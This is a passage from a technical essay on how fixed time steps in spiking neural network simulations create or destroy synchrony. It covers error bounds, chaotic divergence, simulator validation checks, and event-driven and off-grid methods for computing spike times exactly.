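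The number of groups was just as sensitive to other choices. Replacing the one forced spike per millisecond with ordinary random input to every neuron, while keeping the 1 ms step, cut the number by about 90%, to 291. The study gives good evidence that the coarse grid inflated the number of groups, but the 151 that remained at 0.1 ms are not a reliable estimate of how many the exact equations would produce.

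### How the grid inflates a measure of synchrony

The Fano factor in the table is the variance of the number of spikes in a time bin divided by the mean. It is 1 if spikes occur independently at random, and larger if neurons tend to fire together. In 0.5 ms bins, it is about 12 for both versions with a 1 ms grid and about 3 for the fine version, which looks like a fourfold difference in synchrony.

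Part of this difference comes from the choice of bins. If all spikes fall on whole milliseconds, every second 0.5 ms bin is empty and the others contain the full 1 ms count. This alternation adds to the variance. If F is the Fano factor in 1 ms bins and m is the mean number of spikes per millisecond, the 0.5 ms bins have a mean of m/2 and a variance of Fm/2 + m²/4, so their Fano factor is F + m/2. Even neurons that fired independently, apart from sharing the grid, would appear more synchronous in the smaller bins.

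At 3.28 spikes a second each, 1,000 neurons produce 3.28 spikes per millisecond, which would raise the factor from 2.2 to about 3.9. The published value is 12.2, so on these figures the empty bins explain only part of the increase. Bins of 1 ms avoid the problem because each contains exactly one grid point. With these bins, the version with finer integration exceeds the fine-grid version by only about a fifth (2.29 against 1.89).

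### How real synchrony could be lost

A time grid can make even an isolated neuron lose a spike, as in a test by Brette and colleagues. Their neuron has a threshold of 1 and a time constant of 20 ms, and receives 250 random input spikes a second, each of which instantly raises its voltage by 0.1. The program moves each input to the next grid point, which changes how much voltage leaks away between inputs. This causes small errors that the leak later erases, but under strong input the errors can add up before they fade, changing the neuron's spikes.

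With these values, a coarse step can remove a spike. Suppose one input brings the voltage to 0.902 and the next arrives 0.02 ms later. In the exact solution, the voltage leaks to 0.901 before the second input raises it to 1.001, and the neuron fires. If a grid point lies between the two inputs, a program with a step of 0.1 ms records them 0.1 ms apart. The voltage then leaks to 0.8975 and rises only to 0.9975, so the neuron does not fire. A coarse step can also add a spike. If the two inputs are 0.09 ms apart, the voltage stays just below the threshold in the exact solution, but if they fall in the same step, the program adds them without any leak and the neuron fires.

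One missing spike does little harm to a large synchronous event, but a time grid can cause the same error in many neurons at once. For example, the voltages of a group of neurons may all be 5 mV below threshold. A volley of excitatory spikes raises them by 6 mV, and 0.4 ms later a volley of inhibitory spikes lowers them by 6 mV. In the exact solution, the whole group fires between the two volleys. If both volleys fall within one 1 ms step, the program adds them together, computes no net change in voltage, and records no spikes.

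Rounding delays can separate spikes that should arrive together. Suppose a neuron sends signals to a target directly, with a delay of 4.8 ms, and through an intermediate neuron, with two delays of 2.4 ms each. If the intermediate neuron fires as soon as its input arrives, both signals reach the target after 4.8 ms. Rounded to the nearest millisecond, the direct delay becomes 5 ms and the other two become 2 ms each, so the signals arrive 1 ms apart. Each spike is also delayed by half a step on average, and in long chains these delays add up. With a 1 ms step, they total about 3.5 ms over seven neurons.

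The grid can also desynchronize neurons with nearly equal firing rates. Take two uncoupled leaky integrate-and-fire neurons like those in the earlier examples, with drives of 22.80 and 22.78 mV. Their exact periods are 20.97 and 21.03 ms, so if they start together, they stay within 1 ms of each other for about 15 cycles. With a step of 1 ms, their periods become 21 and 22 ms, and they are 1 ms apart after one cycle. Coupling might keep them synchronized, since at 21 ms the slower neuron is only 0.01 mV below its threshold.

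The order of operations within a step can also change spike timing. If a program updates neurons one after another and delivers spikes immediately, a spike can affect neurons later in the list during the same step but reaches earlier ones only in the next step. Pauli and colleagues had a similar problem when they first tried to copy Izhikevich's network. The original program handled arriving spikes at the beginning of a step, while NEST handled them at the end, which shifted deliveries by 1 ms and made the synapses weaker overall. The copy lacked the original's strong gamma peak, and ten runs yielded only five groups. But its learning rules also differed, so the order of operations was only one possible cause. Pairing spikes differently in the learning rule was enough by itself to reduce the number of groups to 11 or fewer.

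### The evidence for loss

The published evidence that a time grid creates synchrony is stronger than the evidence that it destroys synchrony. Researchers have measured the artificial synchrony in the network of Hansel and colleagues and identified its mechanism. Lost synchrony may also be rarer, because a shared reset can lock neurons together, but no comparable mechanism keeps them apart once a grid has separated them, and coupling may bring them together again. But few studies have looked specifically for lost synchrony, so the lack of clear examples is only weak evidence that it is rare.

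The most direct example is the 225-neuron network of Brette and colleagues, where moments of joint firing could vanish as well as shift or appear. This happened even though the neurons barely influenced one another. A spike from inside the network raised a neuron's voltage by 0.0085, less than a tenth of the effect of an external spike. Brette and colleagues do not report how often each change occurred, so their test shows that a time grid can cancel a synchronous event, but not that it lowers synchrony overall.

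Two other papers do not settle whether a coarse time step destroys synchrony. Lee and Farhat (2001), in *The double queue method*, compared an event-driven method with fixed-step methods and found cases where the fixed-step methods were inaccurate enough to suggest false conclusions about a network's dynamics. Their abstract does not specify whether synchrony rose or fell. van Elburg and van Ooyen (2008), in *Generalization of the event-based Carnevale-Hines integration scheme for integrate-and-fire models*, prove that an event-driven method will not jump past a threshold crossing, provided that excitatory currents decay faster than inhibitory ones. They did not simulate a network on a time grid, so their paper has no bearing on the question.

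A network's rhythm can differ between simulators even when the time step is the same. Tikidji-Hamburyan, Narayana and colleagues (2017), in *Software for Brain Network Simulations*, ran two gamma-generating networks in Brian, NEURON and NEST. A network of 5,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with a step of 0.1 ms behaved similarly in all three. A network of 400 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with a step of 0.05 ms oscillated at different frequencies, although the connections and starting values were the same. The researchers could not explain the difference. The simulators did solve the equations by different methods. Their *Corrigendum* (2018) reported that the NEST version had a different type of synapse, so its frequency is not comparable with the other two.

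Other statistics can be robust at an ordinary step. *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers* compared the distribution of intervals between spikes when four simulators ran the same network with a step of 0.1 ms. The distributions from NEST and NEURON differed about as little as two samples from a single simulator. Brian and Auryn, which integrated the equations less precisely, showed larger differences. But this comparison does not test synchrony, because two networks can have the same distribution of intervals even if the neurons fire together in only one of them.

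## The view that a small enough fixed step is sufficient

The simplest response to these errors is to shorten the fixed time step. On this view, a step of 1 ms distorts rhythms and spike patterns only because it is long compared with the events in the network, and a short enough step would make the distortion too small to matter.

There is a good case for this view. The errors and the artifactual synchrony both disappear as the step approaches zero. A fixed step works for any neuron model, including the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which cannot be simulated exactly with an event-driven method. Averages such as firing rates are accurate at much coarser steps than individual spike times are. A theory of consciousness that requires synchrony to within milliseconds does not obviously require spike times that are correct to the microsecond.

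Many modellers have settled on a step of about 0.1 ms. Barabino, Callegari and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Afferent Connectivity Drives Population-Wide Bursting Dynamics in a Computational Model*, used it to simulate 100 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and defended it as a compromise between computational load and fidelity. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, list it among the common standards for a widely used benchmark, a model of the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex.

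Some specialised hardware is built for longer steps. SpiNNaker, a computer made of many small processors for spiking networks, was designed for steps of 1 ms, according to Schöfmann and colleagues. It had to run 20 times slower than real time to simulate the cortical benchmark at 0.1 ms. Its successor is much more powerful, but in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) still base its stated capacity of more than 150,000 neurons per chip on a step of 1 ms.

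### Errors in one run and errors in the average

How small the time step must be depends on what the simulation has to get right. The strong error is the spike-by-spike difference between the simulation and the exact model when both receive the same random input. The weak error is the difference between their averages over many runs. Brette and colleagues found that spikes moved or vanished while the firing statistics stayed the same, so the strong error was large and the weak error small.

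*Numerical analysis for leaky-integrate-fire networks under Euler-Maruyama* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives how quickly each error shrinks. Its main results are for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in layers, where each layer sends spikes only to the next. A spike makes the input current of its targets jump and then decay exponentially, and the current also includes random noise. The Euler-Maruyama method is the Euler method with a random amount added at every step. The program checks the threshold only at grid points.

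The timing error depends on how fast the voltage is rising when it reaches threshold. If the simulated voltage is a small amount d below the exact one and rises at speed a, its spike comes about d/a late. The neuron in the earlier examples rises at 0.3 mV per millisecond near threshold, so an error of 0.03 mV delays its spike by 0.1 ms. With noisy input, the voltage rises much more slowly at some crossings. At 0.03 mV per millisecond, the same error delays the spike by 1 ms.

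Slow crossings are rare enough to limit the damage. For small a, the number of spikes with a crossing speed near a is at most proportional to a, while the squared error each of them causes grows as 1/a². The product is proportional to 1/a, and adding it up over all speeds gives only a logarithm. The mean squared error is therefore at most proportional to

h · (1 + |log h|)^L

where L is the number of layers.

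The bound on the squared error scales with h, so the bound on the typical error scales with the square root of h, apart from logarithmic factors. Making the step ten times smaller reduces this bound only about threefold, and reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. In the noise-free examples, by contrast, the error fell in direct proportion to the step. The actual error may fall faster than the bound, however. For the first layer, the proof by Dou and colleagues contains a sharper estimate, in which the voltage lag d is proportional to h.

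The weak error, which is the error of an average, is at most proportional to the step size h, so a step ten times smaller reduces the bound tenfold. The bound holds for smooth measures of the network's state, such as a filtered firing rate, and gives mathematical support to the idea that averages converge first.

### What the bounds leave out

The logarithms are a problem only in deep networks. Dou and colleagues tested networks of up to nine layers, with steps from 1/32 to 1/512 of the membrane time constant. Across that range h shrinks by a factor of 16, but with nine layers the logarithmic factor grows by a factor of about 77, so the bound increases as the step gets smaller. It starts to decrease only when the step is below about 1/3,000 of the time constant, or 0.003 ms for a neuron with a time constant of 10 ms. The true error may not behave this way, but the bound does not show that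 customary steps are small enough for a deep network.

The strong bound also covers only runs in which every neuron has fired equally often in the simulation and in the exact solution by the end of the run. For a single neuron, the chance of a mismatch is at most roughly proportional to the square root of the step size h. If a mismatch adds the same error however small the step is, the bound on the typical error over all runs scales only with the fourth root of h, so a step ten times finer tightens the bound by a factor of 1.8. The same fourth-root scaling applies when noise acts directly on the voltage, because the exact voltage can then touch the threshold and fall back between two grid points.

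In a large network, mismatches are almost certain. If 77,000 neurons each fire three times a second and their threshold crossings are off by 0.1 ms on average, about 23 neurons will have a spike on the wrong side of the end time, whenever the run ends. The bound for matched runs therefore applies to almost no runs.

Another assumption is that no new input reaches a neuron while the later of the two voltages is catching up. This is plausible in the test network, where each neuron has about six inputs from the layer before. But a cortical neuron that receives 10,000 spikes a second gets one every 0.1 ms on average. A new spike would arrive during even a 0.1 ms delay nearly two-thirds of the time.

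### Rates, synchrony and feedback

Dou and colleagues conclude that a time step can be accurate enough for firing rates and still distort synchrony or synaptic changes that depend on spike timing. They class errors in a single run's synchrony pattern, like errors in the order in which neurons fire, as strong error.

Measures such as Σ are also averages, so the faster convergence of the weak error partly supports the case for small steps. However, the bound on the weak error also depends on how sharply a measure responds to small changes in the network. Moving a spike by 0.1 ms barely changes a firing rate smoothed over 100 ms, but it can greatly change a count of spikes that coincide to within 0.2 ms. The theorem for smooth measures does not cover such a count, because it jumps between whole numbers. The noise-free network of 128 neurons had a considerable error in Σ even with a step of 1/32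 ms.

Brains also have feedback loops, which let a timing error return to the neuron where it started. For recurrent networks without noise, Dou and colleagues derive a bound on the error proportional to

h · e^(λT)

Here T is the length of the run, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow. If λ is negative, differences die out and the error stays proportional to h however long the simulation runs, but if λ is positive, the error can grow exponentially. The result requires that every neuron cross its threshold at more than some minimum speed.

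For recurrent networks with noise, the strong and weak errors scale with the step as before, but only under further assumptions that limit how many neurons fire within the same step, how concentrated voltages are just below threshold, and how many successive connections an error can pass through. Dou and colleagues do not prove that a given network meets these conditions. They point out that when neurons fire in synchronous bursts, the constants in the bounds can become very large, and the strong bound may no longer rule out any error. The temporal binding theory holds that synchronous firing is what matters for awareness, so a guarantee would be most useful for these bursts.

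### Why a chaotic network never converges spike by spike

In a chaotic network λ is positive, which limits how much a smaller step can help. Suppose, for illustration, that small differences grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 20 ms. A step ten times smaller keeps the simulated spikes close to the exact ones for an extra 46 ms. Another tenfold reduction adds 46 ms more but again requires ten times as many steps. An error would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ in one second, unless it first became as large as the activity itself.

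With exact arithmetic, a small enough step would still exist for any run of fixed length. But computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly larger number than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Adding a neuron's thousand synaptic inputs in a different order may therefore change the last digit of its voltage.

For a voltage near 20 mV, the last digit is worth about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ mV. At the assumed rate of growth, a difference in the last digit reaches 1 mV in about two-thirds of a second, or in about a quarter of a second with 32-bit numbers. Once one neuron fires at a different time, its targets receive different input and the two runs diverge. Shortening the step does not help, because the rounding remains and a shorter step requires more additions.

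This is why Morrison and colleagues got completely different spike trains in their chaotic network after changing only the order of addition. Li (2026), in *Input and Horizon Dependent Structural Fidelity in Chunk Coupled Spiking Networks*, tested small changes in wiring by exchanging the targets of pairs of connections. In a network of varied integrate-and-fire neurons, whether an exchange altered any spike in the first 30 ms depended on the input, but by 300 ms every exchange tested had altered the spike record.

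Li also calculated how far synaptic weights could change without altering any spike in a short window. In 710 of 720 cases, a change within that range altered the spike record over a longer window. A run counted as different if even one spike moved, so these tests show that exact agreement is fragile but don't measure how different the runs became.

Accuracy in such a network has to mean statistical agreement, as it does for a climate model that cannot predict the weather on a given day. Defenders of small steps can accept this, because brains are sensitive too. Li cites experiments in living animals in which the effects of a single extra spike spread through the cortex. If one stray spike would have changed how a brain fired, an emulation hardly needs to reproduce one exact sequence of spikes to be faithful. It needs to produce the right kinds of sequences, with the right amount of synchrony.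 The remaining question is whether the usual checks establish that it does.

### How simulators and chips are checked

In *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers* (2014), Zenke and Gerstner simulated a network of 4,000 neurons with steps of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01 ms in their own simulator, Auryn, which uses the Euler method. They compared the results with a NEST simulation that used a more accurate method and a step of 0.1 ms. The distribution of firing rates matched at all three steps, but the irregularity of each neuron's firing, measured by the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its spikes, matched only at 0.01 ms.

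The customary 0.1 ms step passed the test for rates but failed the one for irregularity. The reference run also used a 0.1 ms step, so the failure probably came from the Euler method rather than the grid, and the comparison could not reveal any error caused by the grid itself. Zenke and Gerstner kept 0.1 ms as a compromise between speed and accuracy. They warned that longer steps could produce synchronization that looks like a real effect, but they did not measure synchrony in these tests.

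Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) also used firing rates as their main check in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, which simulated the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. The model has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and ran on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are designed for spiking networks. The researchers stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar and recorded the few hundred neurons that became active. They compared each neuron's average rate over ten trials with its rate in Brian2, and compared the plots of individual spikes by eye.

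Most firing rates agreed with the reference. The main differences came from capping the strongest synapses and changing how the external input reached the sugar neurons. Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with a 1 ms step, and the simulation ran about four times as fast. To fit the coarser grid, they rounded the synaptic delay from 1.8 to 2 ms and the refractory period from 2.2 to 2 ms. The changed input now had a smaller effect, so in this respect the coarser simulation matched the reference better. Two errors had apparently offset each other in the rates, but the rates don't show whether spike times also improved.

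The chips also recorded spikes in a way that was unsuitable for studying synchrony. If several neurons on the same core fired in the same step, the counter recorded the number of spikes but the identity of only one neuron. This affected less than 0.1% of spikes, too few to disturb the average rates. But the unidentified spikes were all simultaneous with another spike, which made them the spikes most needed to study exact coincidences.

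Schöfmann and colleagues made a more demanding comparison. They simulated the cortical benchmark, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, on four Graphcore processors, which were built for machine learning. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time. They compared 15 minutes of simulated activity with a run in NEST, using three measures:

- the firing rate of each neuron
- the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its spikes
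- the correlation between pairs of neurons, from spike counts in bins of 2 ms, for 200 randomly chosen neurons in each population

The distributions were close enough for Schöfmann and colleagues to consider the implementation correct. A version that stored synaptic weights as 16-bit numbers also passed. This could mean that the network's behaviour is robust or that the tests are lenient, and it is impossible to tell which from the tests alone. The benchmark's standard step is 0.1 ms, so if both programs used it, any artifact of that grid would appear in both, and comparing them would not reveal it.

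### What the checks cannot detect

Of the three measures, only the correlation between neurons could show a change in synchrony, because the firing rate and the coefficient of variation each describe a single neuron.

The correlation is computed from binned spike counts, so it cannot detect timing changes that leave each spike in its bin. With 2 ms bins that end on grid points, rounding a network's exact spike times up to the next whole millisecond would move no spike out of its bin. The counts and correlations would stay the same, although many spikes that had been up to 1 ms apart would now be simultaneous. A coarse grid would affect the correlations only if it changed the network's later activity enough to alter the counts.

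Correlations in 2 ms bins depend partly on shorter intervals. If bin edges fall at random, two spikes 0.5 ms apart share a bin 75% of the time, and two simultaneous spikes always do. A network that wrongly turned short gaps into exact coincidences would therefore tend to show higher correlations. But 100 pairs of spikes 0.5 ms apart produce, on average, the same number of shared bins as 75 simultaneous pairs and 25 pairs that are far apart, so matching correlations don't establish that timing is accurate at scales finer than the bin.

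Sampling can also hide a local error. Suppose the simulation wrongly synchronizes a group containing one in every hundred neurons. A random sample of 200 neurons would include about two from that group, and so about one faulty pair among 19,900. The distribution of correlations would look almost the same as without the error, even though a small synchronized group might be what matters in a theory of binding.

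Many studies measure synchrony more coarsely still. Barabino and colleagues wanted to explain bursts in which most of a network fires together, which they identified from activity smoothed over 100 ms. Their 0.1 ms step may be adequate for that purpose. They also checked how it affected the shape and timing of spikes, which is more than many studies do. But matching a real culture's bursts on this scale does not show that the spikes within a burst have the right order or spacing.

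Wide bins are practical because they capture more coincidences from which to estimate a correlation. Two independent neurons that each fire 3.2 times a second, the average in the cortical benchmark, share a 2 ms bin by chance about 18 times in 15 minutes. With 0.1 ms bins, they do so less than once, which is too few to estimate a correlation for a single pair. Reaching 18 again would take five hours of simulated activity. At the speed that Schöfmann and colleagues achieved, those five hours could be simulated in about 13 minutes, so a much finer test is now practical. It would still need a reference that does not use the same time grid, because two simulations with the same step can produce the same wrong result.

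## The view that spike times must be computed between grid points

A simulation with off-grid spikes can serve as that reference, because it does not round spike times to a step. Morrison and colleagues recommend having an off-grid version of a neuron model available even where a grid seems accurate enough. A modeller who suspects an artifact can then swap it in and change nothing else. On a stronger view, any simulation meant to get timing right should use off-grid spikes from the start. A shorter step reduces rounding errors but still restricts all neurons to the same set of spike times, while off-grid methods remove that restriction.

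### Interpolating the spike and correcting the reset

Hansel and colleagues devised a way to correct both the late spike and the late reset of a clock-driven program. Michael Shelley devised it independently, and he and Tao analysed its accuracy. In each step, the program does the following.

1. It advances the voltage to the next grid point as if there were no threshold.
2. If the new voltage is above threshold, it draws a straight line from the old voltage to the new one. The time at which this line meets the threshold becomes the spike time.
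3. It works out which voltage curve passes through the reset value at that time, and gives the neuron the voltage that this curve reaches at the end of the step.

For the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron of the earlier examples, a program with a step of 1 ms computes 19.887 mV at 20 ms and 20.184 mV at 21 ms. A straight line between these points crosses the 20 mV threshold at 20.381 ms. The exact time is 20.369 ms, so the error is 0.012 ms, compared with 0.63 ms when the spike is placed at the next grid point. The neuron then climbs from the reset value for the remaining 0.62 ms and ends the step at 1.38 mV. The exact value is 1.41 mV, and the uncorrected program would give 0 mV.

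This correction also stops neurons A and B, the identical pair that a 1 ms grid synchronized, from spiking at the same time. B started 0.3 ms ahead and now has a spike time of 20.072 ms, so the gap between their spikes is 0.308 ms instead of zero.

Shortening the step from 1 ms to 0.1 ms cuts the error in the interpolated spike time about a hundredfold, to 0.0001 ms, because the distance between a smooth curve and a straight line drawn across it is proportional to the square of the step. A cubic curve fitted to the voltages and slopes at both ends of the step has an error proportional to the fourth power of the step. Shelley and Tao combined this cubic fit with the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method. In their ring of 128 neurons, this gave voltages correct to six digits with a step of 0.5 ms, while the second-order method with straight lines needed a step of 0.01 ms. For eight digits, the two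 methods needed steps of 0.1 ms and about 0.001 ms, respectively.

The fourth-order result depends on the synapse, however. When a spike arrives in the middle of a step, the neuron's input is not smooth at that point, and a method that relies on smoothness across the whole step loses accuracy. Shelley and Tao used a synapse whose response starts very gently, growing as the fifth power of the time since the spike arrived. With the alpha function, which grows linearly at first, the same method was only second-order. With a synapse that switches on instantly, it was first-order, the same as a method that keeps spike times on the grid.

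### Solving for the next spike

An event-driven program avoids this problem because each leap ends at the next event, so no spike arrives in the middle of one. Brette (2007) explains in *Exact simulation of integrate-and-fire models with exponential currents* that exact leaps require a formula for the neuron's state at any later time and a test that predicts from the present state whether and when the neuron will fire. The example neuron meets both conditions as long as its input is constant, and its spike time is 10 ln(23/3) ms.

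A synaptic current usually makes the prediction harder. The current decays at one rate and the voltage leaks at another, so the threshold condition contains two different exponentials and generally can't be solved for the time by rearranging it. Brette's solution applies to currents that jump when a spike arrives and then decay exponentially. Suppose the membrane time constant is 10 ms and the synaptic time constant is 2 ms. If x stands for e^(−t/10), then e^(−t/2) is x⁵, and the threshold condition becomes a polynomial equation in x. A computer can find its roots reliably, and the largest root between 0 and 1 gives the earliest crossing.

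This method allows many different synaptic time constants. In real neurons, however, synapses change the membrane's conductance, so the current they produce also depends on the voltage. *Exact simulation of integrate-and-fire models with synaptic conductances* (Brette, 2006) covers conductances that decay exponentially, but only if they all have the same time constant.

Some neurons with non-linear equations also qualify. Tonnelier, Belmabrouk and Martinez, in *Event-driven simulations of nonlinear integrate-and-fire neurons*, simulated the quadratic integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage rises faster and faster as a spike develops. In suitably scaled units, it obeys

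dV/dt = V² − I_th

If V is below √I_th, it returns to rest. If V is above √I_th, it grows to infinity in a finite time, and the moment at which it does so counts as the spike. When synapses act instantaneously, an arriving spike simply adds a fixed amount to V. From a starting voltage V₀ above √I_th, the time to the next spike is

t = (1/√I_th) · artanh(√I_th / V₀)

If I_th = 1 and V₀ = 2, the formula gives artanh(0.5), or 0.549 units of time, and the program adds a spike at that time to its list. Suppose an inhibitory spike arrives at time 0.2, when V has climbed to 2.98. If it lowers V by 1.5, to 1.48, the formula gives another 0.82 units, and the program moves the entry to 1.02. If it lowers V by 2.5, to 0.48, V is below the threshold of √I_th = 1, and the program deletes the entry.

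With more realistic synapses, the formula for the voltage becomes more complicated, and the program has to search for the crossing time:

| Neuron | Synapse | How the program finds the next spike |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire, too little constant input to fire alone | instantaneous | checks the threshold whenever an excitatory spike arrives |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | exponential currents | finds the roots of a polynomial |
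| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | instantaneous | uses the formula above |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | exponential currents | searches along an exact voltage curve made of Bessel functions |
| Exponential integrate-and-fire, whose voltage rises exponentially near a spike | instantaneous | looks up an integral in a table |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | any | has no exact method |

Tonnelier and colleagues searched for spike times with Newton's method, which improves a guess by repeatedly following the slope of a curve. It found them to about 10⁻⁷ ms in only a few rounds. The program first tested whether the neuron would fire at all, to avoid useless searches.

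### The cost of following every spike

The simulations by Tonnelier and colleagues were slow. Each of their 100 neurons received 10,000 external spikes a second, and one simulated second took about 20 minutes on a laptop. When the neurons did not inhibit one another, every arriving spike required a new search for the next firing time.

To save computing time in a network of 1,000 neurons, they tried computing firing times for only 59 randomly chosen neurons and advancing the simulation to the earliest of these. This left a 5% chance that the chosen spike was not among the earliest 5% in the network. The neurons still synchronized, but the program was no longer exact.

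Cortical neurons normally receive heavy input. A neuron with 10,000 synapses receives a spike every 0.1 ms on average if each input fires once a second. At 3 spikes a second, the typical rate according to Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025) in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, it receives one about every 0.03 ms. Morrison and colleagues calculate that at 1 spike a second, a network of 100,000 neurons needs a billion neuron updates per simulated second, whether the program is event-driven or uses a clock with a step of 0.1 ms. The clock-driven program is then faster because it has no list of events to maintain.

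A single synapse is active much less often. At 3 spikes a second, it carries one spike in roughly 3,000 steps of 0.1 ms. Some simulators therefore update neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrives. This saves a great deal of computation, but spike times still fall on the grid.

The comparison at 0.1 ms also doesn't account for accuracy. In the *EvtSNN* tests, the clock-driven simulator Brian2 came close to the event-driven voltages with a step of 0.01 ms. A clock with that step requires 100,000 updates per neuron per simulated second, while the number of arriving spikes stays between 10,000 and 30,000. An event-driven method therefore compares better as spike times need to be more precise.

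Event-driven programs can also postpone some calculations. Cessac, Rochel and Viéville (2008), in *Introducing numerical bounds to improve event-based neural network simulation*, note that a program can store a time before which a neuron certainly won't fire, and check the neuron again then, instead of always predicting its next spike. If an inhibitory spike arrives in the meantime, the stored time remains valid and needs no recalculation. This also lets an event-driven program include neurons that it can only update by a clock, because the stored time can be the next tick.

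### Exact times under a common clock

Morrison and colleagues found a way to combine off-grid spikes with the simple schedule of a clock. Their method relies on the linear equations of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Three numbers describe the neuron's state: its voltage, its synaptic current, and a third number that determines how the current will rise and fall. If y is the list of these numbers, then between spikes

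y(t + h) = P(h) · y(t)

where P(h) is a matrix that depends only on the length of the interval. Because this solution is exact, advancing the neuron by 0.3 ms and then by 0.7 ms gives the same result as advancing it by 1 ms. The program can therefore divide a step wherever a spike arrives, without adding any error. For each neuron, one step runs as follows.

1. The program sorts the spikes due to arrive during the step by their exact times.
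2. It advances the neuron to the first arrival, adds the effect of that spike, advances to the next arrival, and so on to the end of the step.
3. After each advance, it checks the threshold. If the voltage has crossed it, the program interpolates the crossing time and starts the refractory period from that moment.
4. It sends out the new spike with two numbers, the step in which it occurred and an offset that gives its exact time within the step.

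The step must be no longer than the shortest synaptic delay, so that a spike cannot reach any neuron during the step in which it occurs. When a step begins, the program therefore already has every spike that will arrive during it. It can update the neurons in any order, or on different processors, without a central list of events.

A faster version skips the sorting. In a linear system, the effects of separate spikes add up, so as soon as a spike is sent, the program can calculate its contribution to the target's state at the end of the arrival step. It can add these contributions in any order as they come in. However, it can check the threshold only at the end of each step.

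Morrison and colleagues tested the accuracy of both versions on a single neuron that received 16,000 random spikes a second. They compared interpolation with straight lines (order 1), quadratic curves (order 2) and cubic curves (order 3). With a curve of order n, the errors in voltage and spike time were proportional to hⁿ⁺¹. A plain grid corresponds to order 0. With cubic curves, the error stopped falling at about 10⁻¹⁴ ms, at a step of around 0.001 ms.

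A program has to handle the times of both incoming and outgoing spikes precisely. In an earlier comparison, rounding only the neuron's own spike times was about as bad as rounding both. Rounding only the incoming spike times doesn't work either, because the voltage error then shrinks only in proportion to the time step h, and a better interpolating curve cannot correct that error.

The speed comparison used a network of 12,800 neurons and 15.6 million synapses. With the same step, the grid method was generally faster because it does less work per spike, although at very short steps the run times converged and the off-grid version with sorting was slightly faster. But the off-grid method without sorting reached a given accuracy with a much longer step. It was faster than the grid method when spike-time errors had to be below 0.023 ms, and slower when larger errors were acceptable. A grid has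 a typical error of half a step, so the two methods took equally long for the same accuracy when the grid step was about 0.05 ms, half the customary length.

In tests at other firing rates, the break-even point fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of spikes each neuron received. For a cortical neuron receiving 30,000 spikes a second, about twice as many as in this network, it would therefore be near 0.013 ms. These timings come from computers of about 2006, and different hardware could move the break-even point either way.

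Off-grid simulation is likely to be the better choice for studies of synchrony. In the network of 128 neurons, computing synchrony to within about 1% required spike times accurate to 0.01 ms. At that accuracy, an off-grid simulation would probably be faster as well as more precise.

### Spikes that fall between two checks

The hybrid method checks the threshold both when a spike arrives and at the end of each step. Like a purely clock-driven method, it can still miss a spike if the voltage rises above the threshold and falls back below it between two checks.

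Suppose a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has a 10 ms membrane time constant, a 20 mV threshold and no constant input. Its voltage is 19.9 mV, and its synaptic current is 650 pA and decays with a time constant of 2 ms. The current pushes the voltage over the threshold after 0.21 ms and up to a peak of 20.05 mV after half a millisecond. But the current is decaying, so the leak soon exceeds it, and after 1 ms the voltage has fallen to 19.95 mV. If the program next checks the voltage then, it misses the spike. The neuron's voltage stays near threshold when it should have been reset, and its targets never receive the spike.

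Krishnan, Porta Mana and colleagues (2017), in *Perfect spike detection via time reversal*, found a test that catches every such spike. They work backwards from the threshold, which avoids the slow numerical search needed to find a hidden crossing by following the voltage forward through each step. They take every state in which a neuron could be at the threshold during the coming step, and calculate what state the neuron would have to be in now to get there. These present states fill a region, and the neuron will fire during the step if and only if its current state lies in that region.

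For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with exponential currents, the state consists of the voltage and the synaptic current, and the edge of the region has an explicit formula. With a current of 650 pA and a step of 1 ms, the edge lies at 19.85 mV. The ordinary check at the end of the step detects only neurons that start above 19.96 mV, so it misses neurons that start between these two values, which will also fire.

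The new test shows whether the neuron will fire, but not when. The program searches for the spike time only if the answer is yes, so it avoids most of the slow searches. In simulations of a single neuron with random input, the hybrid method was still 8% to 33% slower with this test than with the ordinary check.

The rate of missed spikes depends mainly on synaptic strength. With very weak synapses, the ordinary check missed fewer than one spike in 100 million checks. In one such case, a neuron received 250,000 spikes a second and fired 7 times a second, so it would lose at most one spike about every 400 seconds, or one in 2,800. With synapses stronger than 1 mV, misses became more frequent, up to one in 500 checks. A neuron with strong synapses needs fewer incoming spikes to fire, so the checks are further apart, and each spike changes the voltage more.

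This perfect test applies only to neurons with linear equations (plus a constant input). With more than two state variables, the edge of the region is harder to calculate, although flat surfaces can approximate it. The test also doesn't prevent artifactual synchrony if the program then rounds the spike times to a grid.

### What "exact" means

Tonnelier and colleagues call a simulation exact if it derives its spike times from an explicit solution of the equations and can therefore compute them up to machine precision. By this definition, both event-driven and clock-driven programs can be either exact or approximate. Morrison and colleagues point out that this depends on whether the neuron's equations have a solution that the program can use. Some event-driven programs work with approximations. For example, *Analytical integrate-and-fire neuron models with conductance-based dynamics for event-driven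 simulation strategies* (2006) requires an analytic solution or at least a simple analytic approximation to it.

A standard 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, which also limits the precision of computed spike times. For a voltage near 20 mV, the smallest possible error is around 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ mV. If the voltage is rising at 1 mV per millisecond, this makes the spike time uncertain by 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ ms.

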